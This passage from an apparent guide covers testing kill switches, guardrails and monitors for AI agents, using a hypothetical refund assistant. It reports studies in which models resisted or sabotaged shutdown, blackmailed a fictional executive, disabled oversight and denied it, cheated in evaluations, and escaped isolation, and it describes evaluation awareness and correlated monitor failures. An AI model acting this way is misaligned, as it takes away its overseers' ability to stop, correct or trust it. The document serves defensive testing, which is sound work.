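| Network access | new orders to the bank | work on the machine itself, and orders the bank already has |
| Credentials | orders for which the bank checks them | connections that the bank approved earlier and doesn't check again |

The tester should make one cut at a time, with the other parts still running. If the shop makes all four cuts at once and the refunds stop, at least one cut worked, but the other three may not have.

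Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. If the shop's payment tool works like this, the assistant can still order refunds after its credentials are revoked, until the next restart. The tester can check this by revoking the credentials in the middle of a run and letting the assistant order another refund, which should fail.

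The NCSC also recommends giving each agent a separate identity and credentials that last as short a time as possible. If the refund assistant shares a password with the agent that orders new stock, revoking that password stops both. Short-lived credentials limit the damage when revocation fails. If the credentials expire after 15 minutes and the shop refuses to renew them, the faulty assistant could pay at most 450 more refunds.

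How much a network cut achieves depends on the set-up. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the four levels of network access in the NCSC's advice:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the model's service.
4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

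The refund assistant has to reach the bank, so it belongs at level 2, and the shop can cut it off by removing the bank from the approved list. Some firewalls apply a changed list only to new connections, so the tester should make the change while a connection to the bank is open. Level 4 is the safest against escape, but it has no outside link to the model that the shop could cut, so the shop would have to stop the model's own program or the whole machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible. This also makes it easier to cut off one without stopping the others.

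### Payments already on their way

Stopping the assistant may not cancel a payment order it has already sent to another system. An opinion article in Gulf News advises a business in this position to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

Suppose the bank accepts only one refund every three seconds, while the faulty assistant orders one every two. When the stop takes effect after 1,880 seconds, the assistant has ordered 940 refunds, the bank has paid about 627, and 313 are waiting. If the shop stops only the assistant, the bank pays the rest over the next 16 minutes, so the time to stop rises from 31 to 47 minutes. If the shop also halts the queue, it prevents the 313 waiting refunds.

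Some agents can create sub-agents to do parts of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, and the stop has to reach those too. The tester can start an overnight run in which the assistant splits the backlog among three sub-agents, then stop the assistant and check which processes are still running. The list of processes should come from the operating system or the cloud provider, because the assistant may not have recorded every sub-agent. The tester should also try stopping the assistant just as it is starting a sub-agent, since a command sent to the existing sub-agents could miss the new one.

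The shop's fallback could undo the stop. It switches to a second model after three failed requests, and cutting the link to the main model makes requests fail, as an outage would. The second model would take over the chats about half a minute later. If the fault is in the order data or the instructions, that model could keep paying the same wrong refunds. The stop command therefore has to block the fallback's payments too.

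After the stop, the tester should wait longer than the longest retry delay. If the assistant retries failed payments after an hour, seeing no activity for five minutes is weak evidence that it has stopped. The test should also cover jobs scheduled for the next night. As in the guardrail tests, the evidence should come from the dummy payment service's records.

### A switch that works without the assistant

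A kill switch has to work even if the model stops following instructions. Typing "stop" into a chat isn't enough, because the model receives it as more text and may not follow it. In long tasks, the software may also compress earlier text to make room, and the NCSC warns that important constraints can get lost when this happens. It advises against relying on prompts alone.

Other ways of depending on the assistant are harder to notice:

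- The stop button runs on the same server that the faulty assistant is overloading.
- The stop command joins the same queue as the refunds. With 313 refunds ahead of it, it would arrive 16 minutes late.
- The alert goes out by email, and the assistant handles the shop's email.
- The assistant's credentials allow it to change the switch's settings.

The tester can expose such links by freezing the assistant's program so that it can't respond, then pressing the switch while the queue is full. The payments should still stop.

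The switch can also break. To guard against this, the payment tool can require a "continue" signal from the switch every 30 seconds and stop paying refunds if none arrives. If the switch fails during the fault, at most 15 more refunds go out. However, any brief network problem could also stop legitimate refunds.

### Knight Capital

Automated systems ran out of control long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

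Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. On that server, incoming orders started an old function that the firm had not used for years. The function did not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

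Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident, so they looked for the cause while the system went on trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made matters worse, because the old function then started on those servers as well.

Returning to an earlier version is a repair, so it works only if the diagnosis is right. Cutting the connection to the stock exchanges would have required no diagnosis. In a drill, the refund shop should therefore hide the cause of the fault from its staff and see whether they stop the payments before investigating.

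### What should a stop test measure?

The shop runs the faulty assistant in a copy of its system and lets the automatic pause stop it. The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | How the shop counts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | from the first wrong refund to the last | 94 seconds |
| Actions after the command | wrong refunds in the payment service's records after the stop command | 17 |
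| Surviving processes | programs still running one minute after the command | 1 |
| Actions that nobody can undo | wrong refunds that the shop can no longer cancel | 24 of 47 |
| Accidental activations | stops without a real fault in the past year | 2 |

The shop expected 40 wrong refunds and got 47. The command should have taken 20 seconds to work but took 34, and the surviving process is the first place to look for the reason. If the bank lets the shop cancel a payment for up to 45 seconds, a stop procedure that immediately cancels recent refunds can reverse 23 of the 47, leaving 24 irreversible.

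Accidental activations reduce the staff's trust, as a monitor's false alarms do. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent some of them, but if approval takes five minutes, the assistant will issue another 150 refunds in that time. The shop could require approval only for switching off the whole model and let any employee on call pause the assistant, since a short pause is easy to reverse.

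The measured time to stop a system can depend heavily on when the count starts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop the cybersecurity test in which agents had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an alert on the morning of 28 July showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within one hour of the alert. But the agents' actions had begun on 25 July, so the time to stop was about three days when counted from then.

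Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after several such incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during tests. For AISI's test, this could save far more time than a faster shutdown.

### From a copy to an unannounced drill

The shop should start testing in the copy of its system that can't pay out money, where it can safely cause the worst faults and make each cut separately. But the copy has its own credentials, a dummy bank and perhaps fewer servers, so the switch could still fail on the live system.

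Next, the shop can send 1% of live traffic, about 100 requests a day, to a separate instance of the assistant with its own identity, and stop that instance for half an hour during a working day. Only about two customers have to wait, and the test covers the real bank connection and credentials. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agents during office hours first, then at nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective, and the shop can schedule its drills in the same order.

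A partial test can miss a fault like the one on Knight's eighth server. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on eight servers and the stop command doesn't reach one of them. Testing one randomly chosen server has only a one-in-eight chance of finding the fault. In a real emergency, the missed server would keep paying one wrong refund every 16 seconds, or 5,400 a day. So the shop has to stop the entire live assistant at least once, at a quiet hour and with extra staff for the human queue.

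In the last stage, the manager calls without warning at three in the morning on a public holiday. By arrangement, the usual contact is on a plane, so the drill now tests whether the phone list is up to date, whether the deputy answers, and whether the deputy's login still works. The supplier's emergency contact belongs on the list too, since the shop may not be able to stop everything itself. IT Brew asks who may press the button when AI is part of purchased software, the vendor or the customer's head of IT.

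A phone list often doesn't make clear who has the authority to stop a system. In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A reprint in New Business adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". But they often have incentives not to. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told USA TODAY that shutting down a data centre exposes a company to liability and angry customers. He argues that it might never be rational for the people in charge of the switch to use it if they aren't liable for the damage when they don't.

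At the shop, the deputy might know how to stop the assistant but call the owner for permission first. If that takes 12 minutes, the assistant issues 360 refunds in the meantime. The shop can give the deputy written authority to pause the assistant and promise not to blame anyone for a reasonable false alarm. The next drill will show whether the deputy trusts that promise enough to pause the assistant without calling first.

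After 12 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 22%. To bring it down to 1%, the shop would need about 300 drills in a row without a failure. It can run the technical part automatically every night, but it can't wake its staff that often, so the human part will remain less certain.

### Keeping the evidence and starting again

Someone in a hurry may delete the faulty assistant's server, and with it the best record of what happened. It is better to disconnect the server from the network and keep a copy of its memory and disks. The NCSC recommends storing logs in a form that nobody can change, so that investigators can trust them. After a drill, an employee who wasn't involved should check for gaps in the log by trying to match each of the 47 wrong refunds to an entry.

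Harmful traces can also remain outside the company. One agent in AISI's test left public instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these instructions. Stopping the original agent would not have removed any of this material, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clean it up. An organisation that restarts its agents before such a clean-up may cause the same problem again.

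A restart needs its own test because an assistant may keep a list of unfinished tasks. If the shop stops it halfway through a list of wrong refunds, it may issue the next one as soon as it restarts. The tester can leave one wrong refund on the list and another in the payment queue, restart the system, and check that neither is paid. The shop should name who approves a restart, issue new credentials, and begin with 1% of the traffic.

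### Can one switch stop a model everywhere?

Several critics argue that there is no such thing as an AI kill switch. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so they have no single off switch. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that the program around a model can switch to another company's model if it loses its connection to the first. Such a program can be as short as 20 to 30 lines and run anywhere on the internet. In his view, only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

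Copies of a model are a further problem, because a supplier can switch off its own service but not the copies that others run. A model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

This objection is convincing against any promise to stop a model everywhere, but it matters much less to the refund shop, which only has to stop payments from its own bank account. If every refund needs the shop's credentials, revoking them stops refunds no matter which model orders them or where the program runs. Vermeer similarly says that in a single building or data centre, a stop can be as easy as cutting the power or the internet connection, while a global one might mean shutting down the internet.

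Agents that have already acted on other people's systems fall between these two cases. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's misconfigured tests ran on 15 real systems. Switching off the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the control into AI chips so that they work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Even then, older chips without the mechanism would keep working.

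### What do kill-switch products promise?

Software companies now sell kill switches, but their claims about them need testing. ServiceNow says its AI Control Tower can pause, redirect or stop any agent in a company with a single action. On stage, its president pressed one button after a simulated alert, and the agent lost its permissions. This showed that the button can work in a prepared example. But because the alert was scripted, the demonstration didn't include the time people need to notice a real fault and decide what to do.

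You can't tell much about what a kill switch does from its name. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), a manual for what appears to be a separate feature, describes a daily check for agents that start repeatedly on the same record. By default, the check only sends warning emails. If the customer turns on the stricter mode, it also disables the trigger that starts the agent, but only after three days in a row in which at least 25 records each went over the limit of five starts.

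That may be reasonable for its stated purpose of avoiding paying for useless activity, but it would not help with the shop's fault. At one refund every two seconds, the assistant would pay about 130,000 refunds in three days. If each refund belonged to a different order, no record would reach the limit and the feature would never react. The count also starts again from the first day after a customer turns a disabled trigger back on.

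MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft, an operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This matches much of the stop sequence, but the shop should still ask for a trial on a copy of its own system. The shop can run the trial with the faulty assistant, the full payment queue and the three sub-agents, and compare the results with its own table of measures.

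MuleSoft also claims that the order to stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". To test that claim, the shop would need an agent that tries to evade the switch, because a faulty assistant that keeps paying refunds does nothing to resist.

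## Could the AI itself interfere with being shut down?

The refund shop can stop its assistant in two ways. In a cooperative stop, the shop sends the model a message telling it to finish, which works only if the model acts on the message. In a non-cooperative stop, the shop revokes the assistant's credentials, cuts its connection to the bank or switches off its server, which should work whatever the model does. A test therefore measures the model's behaviour if the stop is cooperative and the shop's engineering if it is not.

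A stop can work without the model's help because a separate program carries out the actions the model chooses. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, notes that this program is conventional software, which its owner can stop by conventional means. If a model writes "I will not stop", this has no effect unless the program has permission to act on what the model writes next.

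The two stops need separate tests because a broken switch can go unnoticed when the model obeys the instruction to stop. Suppose the shop's stop command sends the model an instruction to finish and also revokes its credentials. The model obeys 98% of the time, and the revocation fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, payments continue after only 0.2% of stops, so 12 drills have about a 2% chance of revealing the problem. If the shop leaves out the instruction and only revokes the credentials, that chance rises to 72%.

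### Why might a model resist?

In these experiments, "resisting" means acting to keep a run going after a stop order. It does not imply that the model wants to survive.

In theory, staying on is useful for almost any goal, because an agent can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this for idealised agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the proof assumes an agent that cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with its own off switch. He adds that an agent may have goals that conflict with staying on, such as respect for what people want. The theory is a good reason to test for resistance, but it can't predict how often a given model will resist.

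### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems. The study covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

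An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. According to Perez, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A developer would expect the opposite, since the system prompt is supposed to rank above the user's message.

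Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which took priority. The researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
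| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the team counted any delay as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on its non-compliance rate at 0.3%, but only for this test and this wording. The researchers expect that resistance could return in a modified version.

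Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording, and it worked less well than their own. Both results show that behaviour depends heavily on wording. The DeepMind team considers this evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation.

One commenter on the post objected that a model which resists because shutdown would stop it finishing a task is doing what the theory predicts. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning in one case and leave it intact in others. One of the researchers replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. This distinction matters for predicting what future models will do, but it matters less to the shop. A refund that goes out after the stop order costs the same whatever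 the reason, and the experiments show that a stop that relies on the model's cooperation can fail because one sentence is missing from the instructions.

### Agents that protect other agents

A newer experiment removed the task that the models might have been trying to finish. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, which tested whether agents interfere when another agent is due to be shut down. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

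*KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, reports that the agents had only been told to explore their environment. An unfinished assignment therefore can't explain the interference. But an agent with nothing else to do may treat the shutdown mechanism as the thing to explore. That would fit another finding, that giving agents a task unrelated to the shutdown almost completely eliminated the interference.

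Other changes had smaller effects. Interference was more frequent when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. It was less frequent when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger or when the environment made shutdown seem routine. An explicit ban reduced interference but didn't end it. The 38.3% figure is an average, and Palisade's results show that models can differ widely.

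The refund assistant normally has an unrelated task, so the low rates may be more relevant to it than the average. However, etailment reports that interference rose again when the agent's task itself triggered the shutdown, and triggering shutdowns would be part of the job of an agent that supervises the assistant. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an earlier study from two Californian universities in which models also acted to keep other models running. It also notes that companies are starting to use agents to supervise other agents. The shop can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program or an employee stop the assistant.

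### How far do the experiments reach?

None of these studies shows that deployed systems resist real shutdowns. Perez notes that the experiments use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in the real world. He contrasts an Anthropic experiment, in which leading models that faced decommissioning blackmailed a fictional executive in 79% to 96% of runs, with a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which the misalignment rate for resisting shutdown was 15.8%. That rate was among the lowest of the motives tested, and below the 26.0% for avoiding effort.

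He also argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows strategic resistance outside the laboratory. The agents there did break out of their isolation and try to evade an automated scorer, but that is different from resisting an order to stop, and only weak evidence of how they would have reacted to one.

Agents can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a customer could do this to the refund assistant, all the other customers would have to wait for staff. The shop should also send stop orders from people without the authority to give them, and check that the assistant keeps working.

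### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in normal use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, but Perez notes that managers and engineers were responsible for that scheme.

Suppose the shop sends its assistant a stop order in 300 test runs and it obeys every time. The 95% upper bound on its rate of resistance is then 1%. But if the assistant recognises 90% of the tests and always obeys in those, only the other 30 runs show how it would behave in normal use, and the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no bound, however many there are.

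Suspicion of a test can also have the opposite effect, and it may have caused some of Gemini's resistance to shutdown in the maths test. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply at once. When it was instructed to allow shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but it did so in 89% of them. Confirming that suspicion caused the resistance would also require knowing how often Gemini had the same suspicion when it complied.

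*SayDo* (2026) reports tests of models controlling a simulated robot. In dangerous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected an evaluation in 19% of cases when they gave a single response, and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these suspected evaluations came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others.

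This difference doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model more careful, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be those with the most obvious danger. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

Such figures include only cases where a model writes that it may be being tested. The reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. A low rate may therefore mean that the model rarely recognises tests, or that it recognises them without mentioning it in its visible reasoning.

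Developers with access to a model's internal activity could also weaken its signals of evaluation awareness and repeat the shutdown test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found such signals and showed that researchers could strengthen or weaken them by changing the model's internal activity as it ran. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against suppressing evaluation awareness as a whole, because models frame tests in different ways, which affect their behaviour differently. A model that takes a shutdown test for a maths exam might carry on with the problems, while one that takes it for a test of obedience might stop. Testers should therefore record what kind of test the model thought it was in, as well as how often it suspected a test.

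The refund shop can't change the internal activity of its supplier's model. It can make the test look like an ordinary night's work, with real orders and realistic delays, but it can't be sure the model won't recognise the test.

### Passing the switch without the model's help

The shop should still measure how its assistant responds to a stop order. The stop order should arrive halfway through a list of refunds, so that the assistant still has work to finish. Some runs should include the conditions that increased interference in the experiments, such as other agents and a shutdown that sounds final. The tester counts the runs in which the assistant sends another payment order or tries to change the stop mechanism. The result can help the shop choose between models, limit the assistant's permissions and notice a change after an update, but it shouldn't count towards whether the kill switch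 passes its test.

The tester can replace the model in the copy of the system with a simple program that ignores every stop message and keeps ordering refunds with the assistant's credentials. The switch passes if the dummy payment service records no new payment after the time limit. This program can't recognise a test or decide to cooperate, so the result depends only on the shop's engineering. The tester can use the same program in the drills and separate cuts described for the kill switch.

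Asking the assistant whether it has stopped cannot replace those records. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and denied it when asked. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged doing so.

The employee who decides whether to stop the run shouldn't rely on the assistant's own summary either. In a drill, the tester can supply a reassuring but false summary and see whether the employee checks the bank's records before letting the run continue.

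A simple program doesn't look for gaps as a capable agent might, so the shop should also give human testers the assistant's permissions in the copy and ask them to keep payments going after the stop. If any of them succeeds, the switch has failed. Their failure would be weaker evidence that the switch works, because they may miss a route that a model would find, the way OpenAI's agents found one before the Hugging Face break-in. In case that happens, the shop can arrange a stop outside its own systems, such as a call asking the bank to freeze the refund account. It should also test this by timing how long the bank takes to freeze it.

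## What do separate test results say about the whole system, and for how long?

Suppose the refund shop adds a second check behind its guardrail, another language model that reads every draft the guardrail has passed. The guardrail misses 5% of unsafe drafts and the second check misses 20%, so the shop might expect the two together to miss 5% × 20%, or 1%. That is correct only if the second check does as well on the drafts the guardrail misses as on all the others. The general rule is

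joint miss rate = guardrail's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the drafts the guardrail missed

To find the last figure, the shop runs both checks on the same 200 seeded drafts:

| | Second check catches | Second check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail catches | 158 | 32 | 190 |
| Guardrail misses | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The second check misses 8 of the 10 that the guardrail misses, so the joint miss rate is 8 in 200, or 4%. If the checks were independent, an overlap this large would occur in fewer than one test in 10,000. With ten unsafe drafts a day, the guardrail alone lets one through every two days, and both checks together let one through every two and a half days. If the checks were independent, they would let one through every ten days.

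The second check also raises false alarms. If it wrongly blocks another 1% of harmless drafts, about 100 more customers a day wait for staff. It stops one more unsafe draft every ten days, so about 1,000 customers are delayed needlessly for each additional unsafe draft stopped.

The shop could not have learned this from two separate test reports, because miss rates of 5% and 20% are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0% to 5%. It has to compare the verdicts case by case. Even then, 8 out of 10 gives a 95% interval from 49% to 94%, so the shop should collect more drafts that the guardrail misses and run the second check on them.

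### Why do different checks miss the same cases?

Some drafts are hard for any checker. Suppose 20 of the 200 seeded drafts are hard, for example because the reply identifies another customer without giving her name. The guardrail misses 10 of these and none of the others. The second check misses 16 of the hard drafts, or 80%, and 24 of the other 180. Even if the two checks are independent within the hard group, the second will miss about 80% of the ten drafts the guardrail missed, which gives the eight in the table. Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites work by Littlewood and Miller, who modelled how programs fail together even when their developers deliberately use different methods.

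Language models can also fail together because many share designs and learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

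Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to give the same wrong answer. But so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying the second check from another supplier is therefore sensible, but it doesn't show that the two checks fail independently.

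The 60% figure can't be used in the shop's formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. When a check can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", two wrong verdicts on the same input always match.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured something closer to joint failure. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The typical correlation among people is 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from other research. Part of the models' correlation may come from the questions, because an unexpected event makes all forecasts less accurate. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat three models as three independent opinions.

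Safety judges seem to agree less. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against manipulation over several messages, found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. It used the φ coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no results are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Even a moderate correlation can greatly increase the joint miss rate when misses are rare. In the shop's example, φ between the two checks' misses is only 0.34, but both checks miss together four times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

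A check that works by a different method may add more than another language model would. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine language-model monitors on detecting data leaks. In the version where a single record contained all the necessary evidence, a 20-line rule was right every time, while the monitors averaged 60.9%, not far above guessing. Two leading models had also approved an earlier version of the benchmark, but a simple statistical test then found a bias in it that invalidated three of the findings.

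Rules also miss cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a layer of fixed rules had a miss rate of 52.9% on one set of agent actions, while three model judges had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2%. We can't tell from these figures which combination is best, because they don't show how often the errors overlap. If the three judges' errors were independent, all three would be wrong in about 0.4% of cases, but if they always made the same mistakes, it would be about 15%. The shop could add a rule that compares every name and address in a reply with the order record, then count how many of the eight shared misses it catches.

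### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure can also begin outside the models. The shop should list what its controls share and remove each shared part in turn, in the copy of its system that can't pay out money:

| Shared part | What could fail together | How the shop can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | the assistant, the guardrail and the judge misread the same request | compare their mistakes case by case |
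| Training data | checks from two suppliers miss the same kind of violation | run both on the same seeded drafts |
| Cloud provider | the assistant, the guardrail and the second model go offline | cut the connection to the provider |
| Login system | staff can open neither the human queue nor the kill switch | block staff logins during a drill |

The login system may be the most dangerous of these. A cloud outage that stops the guardrail will probably stop the assistant too. But if only staff logins fail, the assistant may keep paying refunds with credentials it already has, while staff can't log in to use the kill switch.

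### Are end-to-end tests the only ones that count?

Controls also affect one another, so the system can fail even if each control passes its own test. In the refund shop, cutting the link to the main model to stop the system can start the second model, so the system keeps running. A guardrail that fails closed sends 417 drafts an hour to staff, who may then approve them without reading them. One could conclude that only tests of the whole system count.

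The shop does need such tests, and it can run them by sending seeded bad requests through the complete copy while one or two controls are broken. Five live controls (guardrail, second check, monitor, fallback and kill switch) give 5 single faults and 10 pairs. Twenty requests for each of these 15 conditions make 300 runs, which is manageable.

OpenAI did something similar with a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This tests the model and its safeguards together, but on incidents the developers already knew about.

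But end-to-end runs can't replace the separate tests. If a wrong refund goes out, the shop can't tell from the result alone whether the guardrail misjudged the draft, never received it, or blocked it and the fallback then paid the refund anyway. The runs also give the guardrail few unsafe drafts to judge, because the model refuses many bad requests. The shop still needs separate tests to find and measure the faulty part, along with end-to-end runs to find interactions between parts.

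### How long does a pass last?

A kill switch that worked in January may have failed by June. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with industrial protective systems, has a simple formula for this, from the international standard IEC 61508.

Suppose hidden faults disable the shop's kill switch at an average rate r, and the shop tests the switch at intervals of T. Immediately after a successful test, the chance that the switch is dead is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line, reaching about rT just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

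average chance that the switch is dead when needed ≈ rT/2

With one failure in five years, r is 0.2 a year. Yearly tests give an average of 0.2 × 1 / 2, or 10%, and monthly tests give 0.2 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.8%. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, equivalently describe this average as the share of the interval during which the safety function is down.

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test finds every fault, that the shop repairs each fault quickly once found, and that the repair leaves the switch as good as new.

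An incomplete test can limit how much frequent testing helps. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years, so its average probability of failing when needed is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects the causes of 0.009 of those 0.016 yearly failures, lowers the average to 1.5%. Testing more often than that hardly helps, because the causes that the partial test can't detect account for 1.4 percentage points by themselves.

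The shop's nightly automatic test of its kill switch is also partial. If half of the failures are technical and half involve people, such as a deputy whose login has lapsed, the test covers only the technical half. With one full drill a year, the human half still contributes 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. A monthly drill would cut that to 0.4%.

The formula is meant for controls that rarely have to act. According to HSE, the number of demands expected between two tests should be far below one, so that a test finds a fault before the control is needed in a real emergency. A kill switch that the shop needs once in two years meets this condition with monthly tests, because only 0.04 demands are expected between tests. The guardrail receives about 300 demands a month, so it needs continuous checks such as marker requests.

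A spare switch helps much less if both can fail from the same cause. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg Due to changes during the operational lifetime* (2021), a manufacturer's paper, includes a formula for two channels in which β stands for the share of failures that disable both. If every test finds every fault, the average chance that both are dead is

((1 − β)rT)²/3 + βrT/2

If two kill switches are tested monthly and share no causes of failure, the chance that both fail when needed is about 0.009%. If one failure in ten disables both, the chance rises to 0.09%, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of it. A login system that both switches use could easily have that effect.

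### Where software breaks the formula

Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so a fault in the stop command is there from installation. RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a text on the statistics of safety software, points out that the IEC average is mainly meant for hardware. For software that acts on demand, it proposes a fixed probability of failure per demand. Under that model, waiting longer between tests does harm only if something changes in the meantime.

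Suppose the shop changes its system 20 times a year, and each change has a 1% chance of breaking the kill switch. That is an average of 0.2 failures a year, the same rate as before, but the shop now knows when the faults can appear. If it tests the switch before each new version goes live, these faults never reach customers. The shop still needs regular scheduled tests to catch faults from changes it doesn't hear about, such as an expired certificate or an unannounced update by a supplier.

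Neither the IEC formula nor the fixed probability accounts for changes in live traffic, so the shop still has to check the guardrail's miss rate on fresh samples.

These changes should void a result until the shop has repeated the test:

| Change | Why the old result no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the assistant's model | it may make different mistakes or produce more unsafe drafts | quality test, seeded test, end-to-end runs |
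| New version of the judge | the quality score may move although the assistant is the same | comparison with human labels |
| Changed prompt or refund policy | the right verdicts may change | relabel the cases, then repeat the seeded test |
| New tool or route | its actions may bypass the guardrail or survive a stop | fault injection, kill-switch test |
| New kinds of user | their requests may differ from the test cases | seeded test on a fresh sample |

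A policy change can make a test set outdated. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a refund on day 20 changes from a harmless case to a bad one. A guardrail that still follows the old policy would then score well on the old test set.

A new kind of model can make existing tests inadequate. OpenAI reports that when its employees began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

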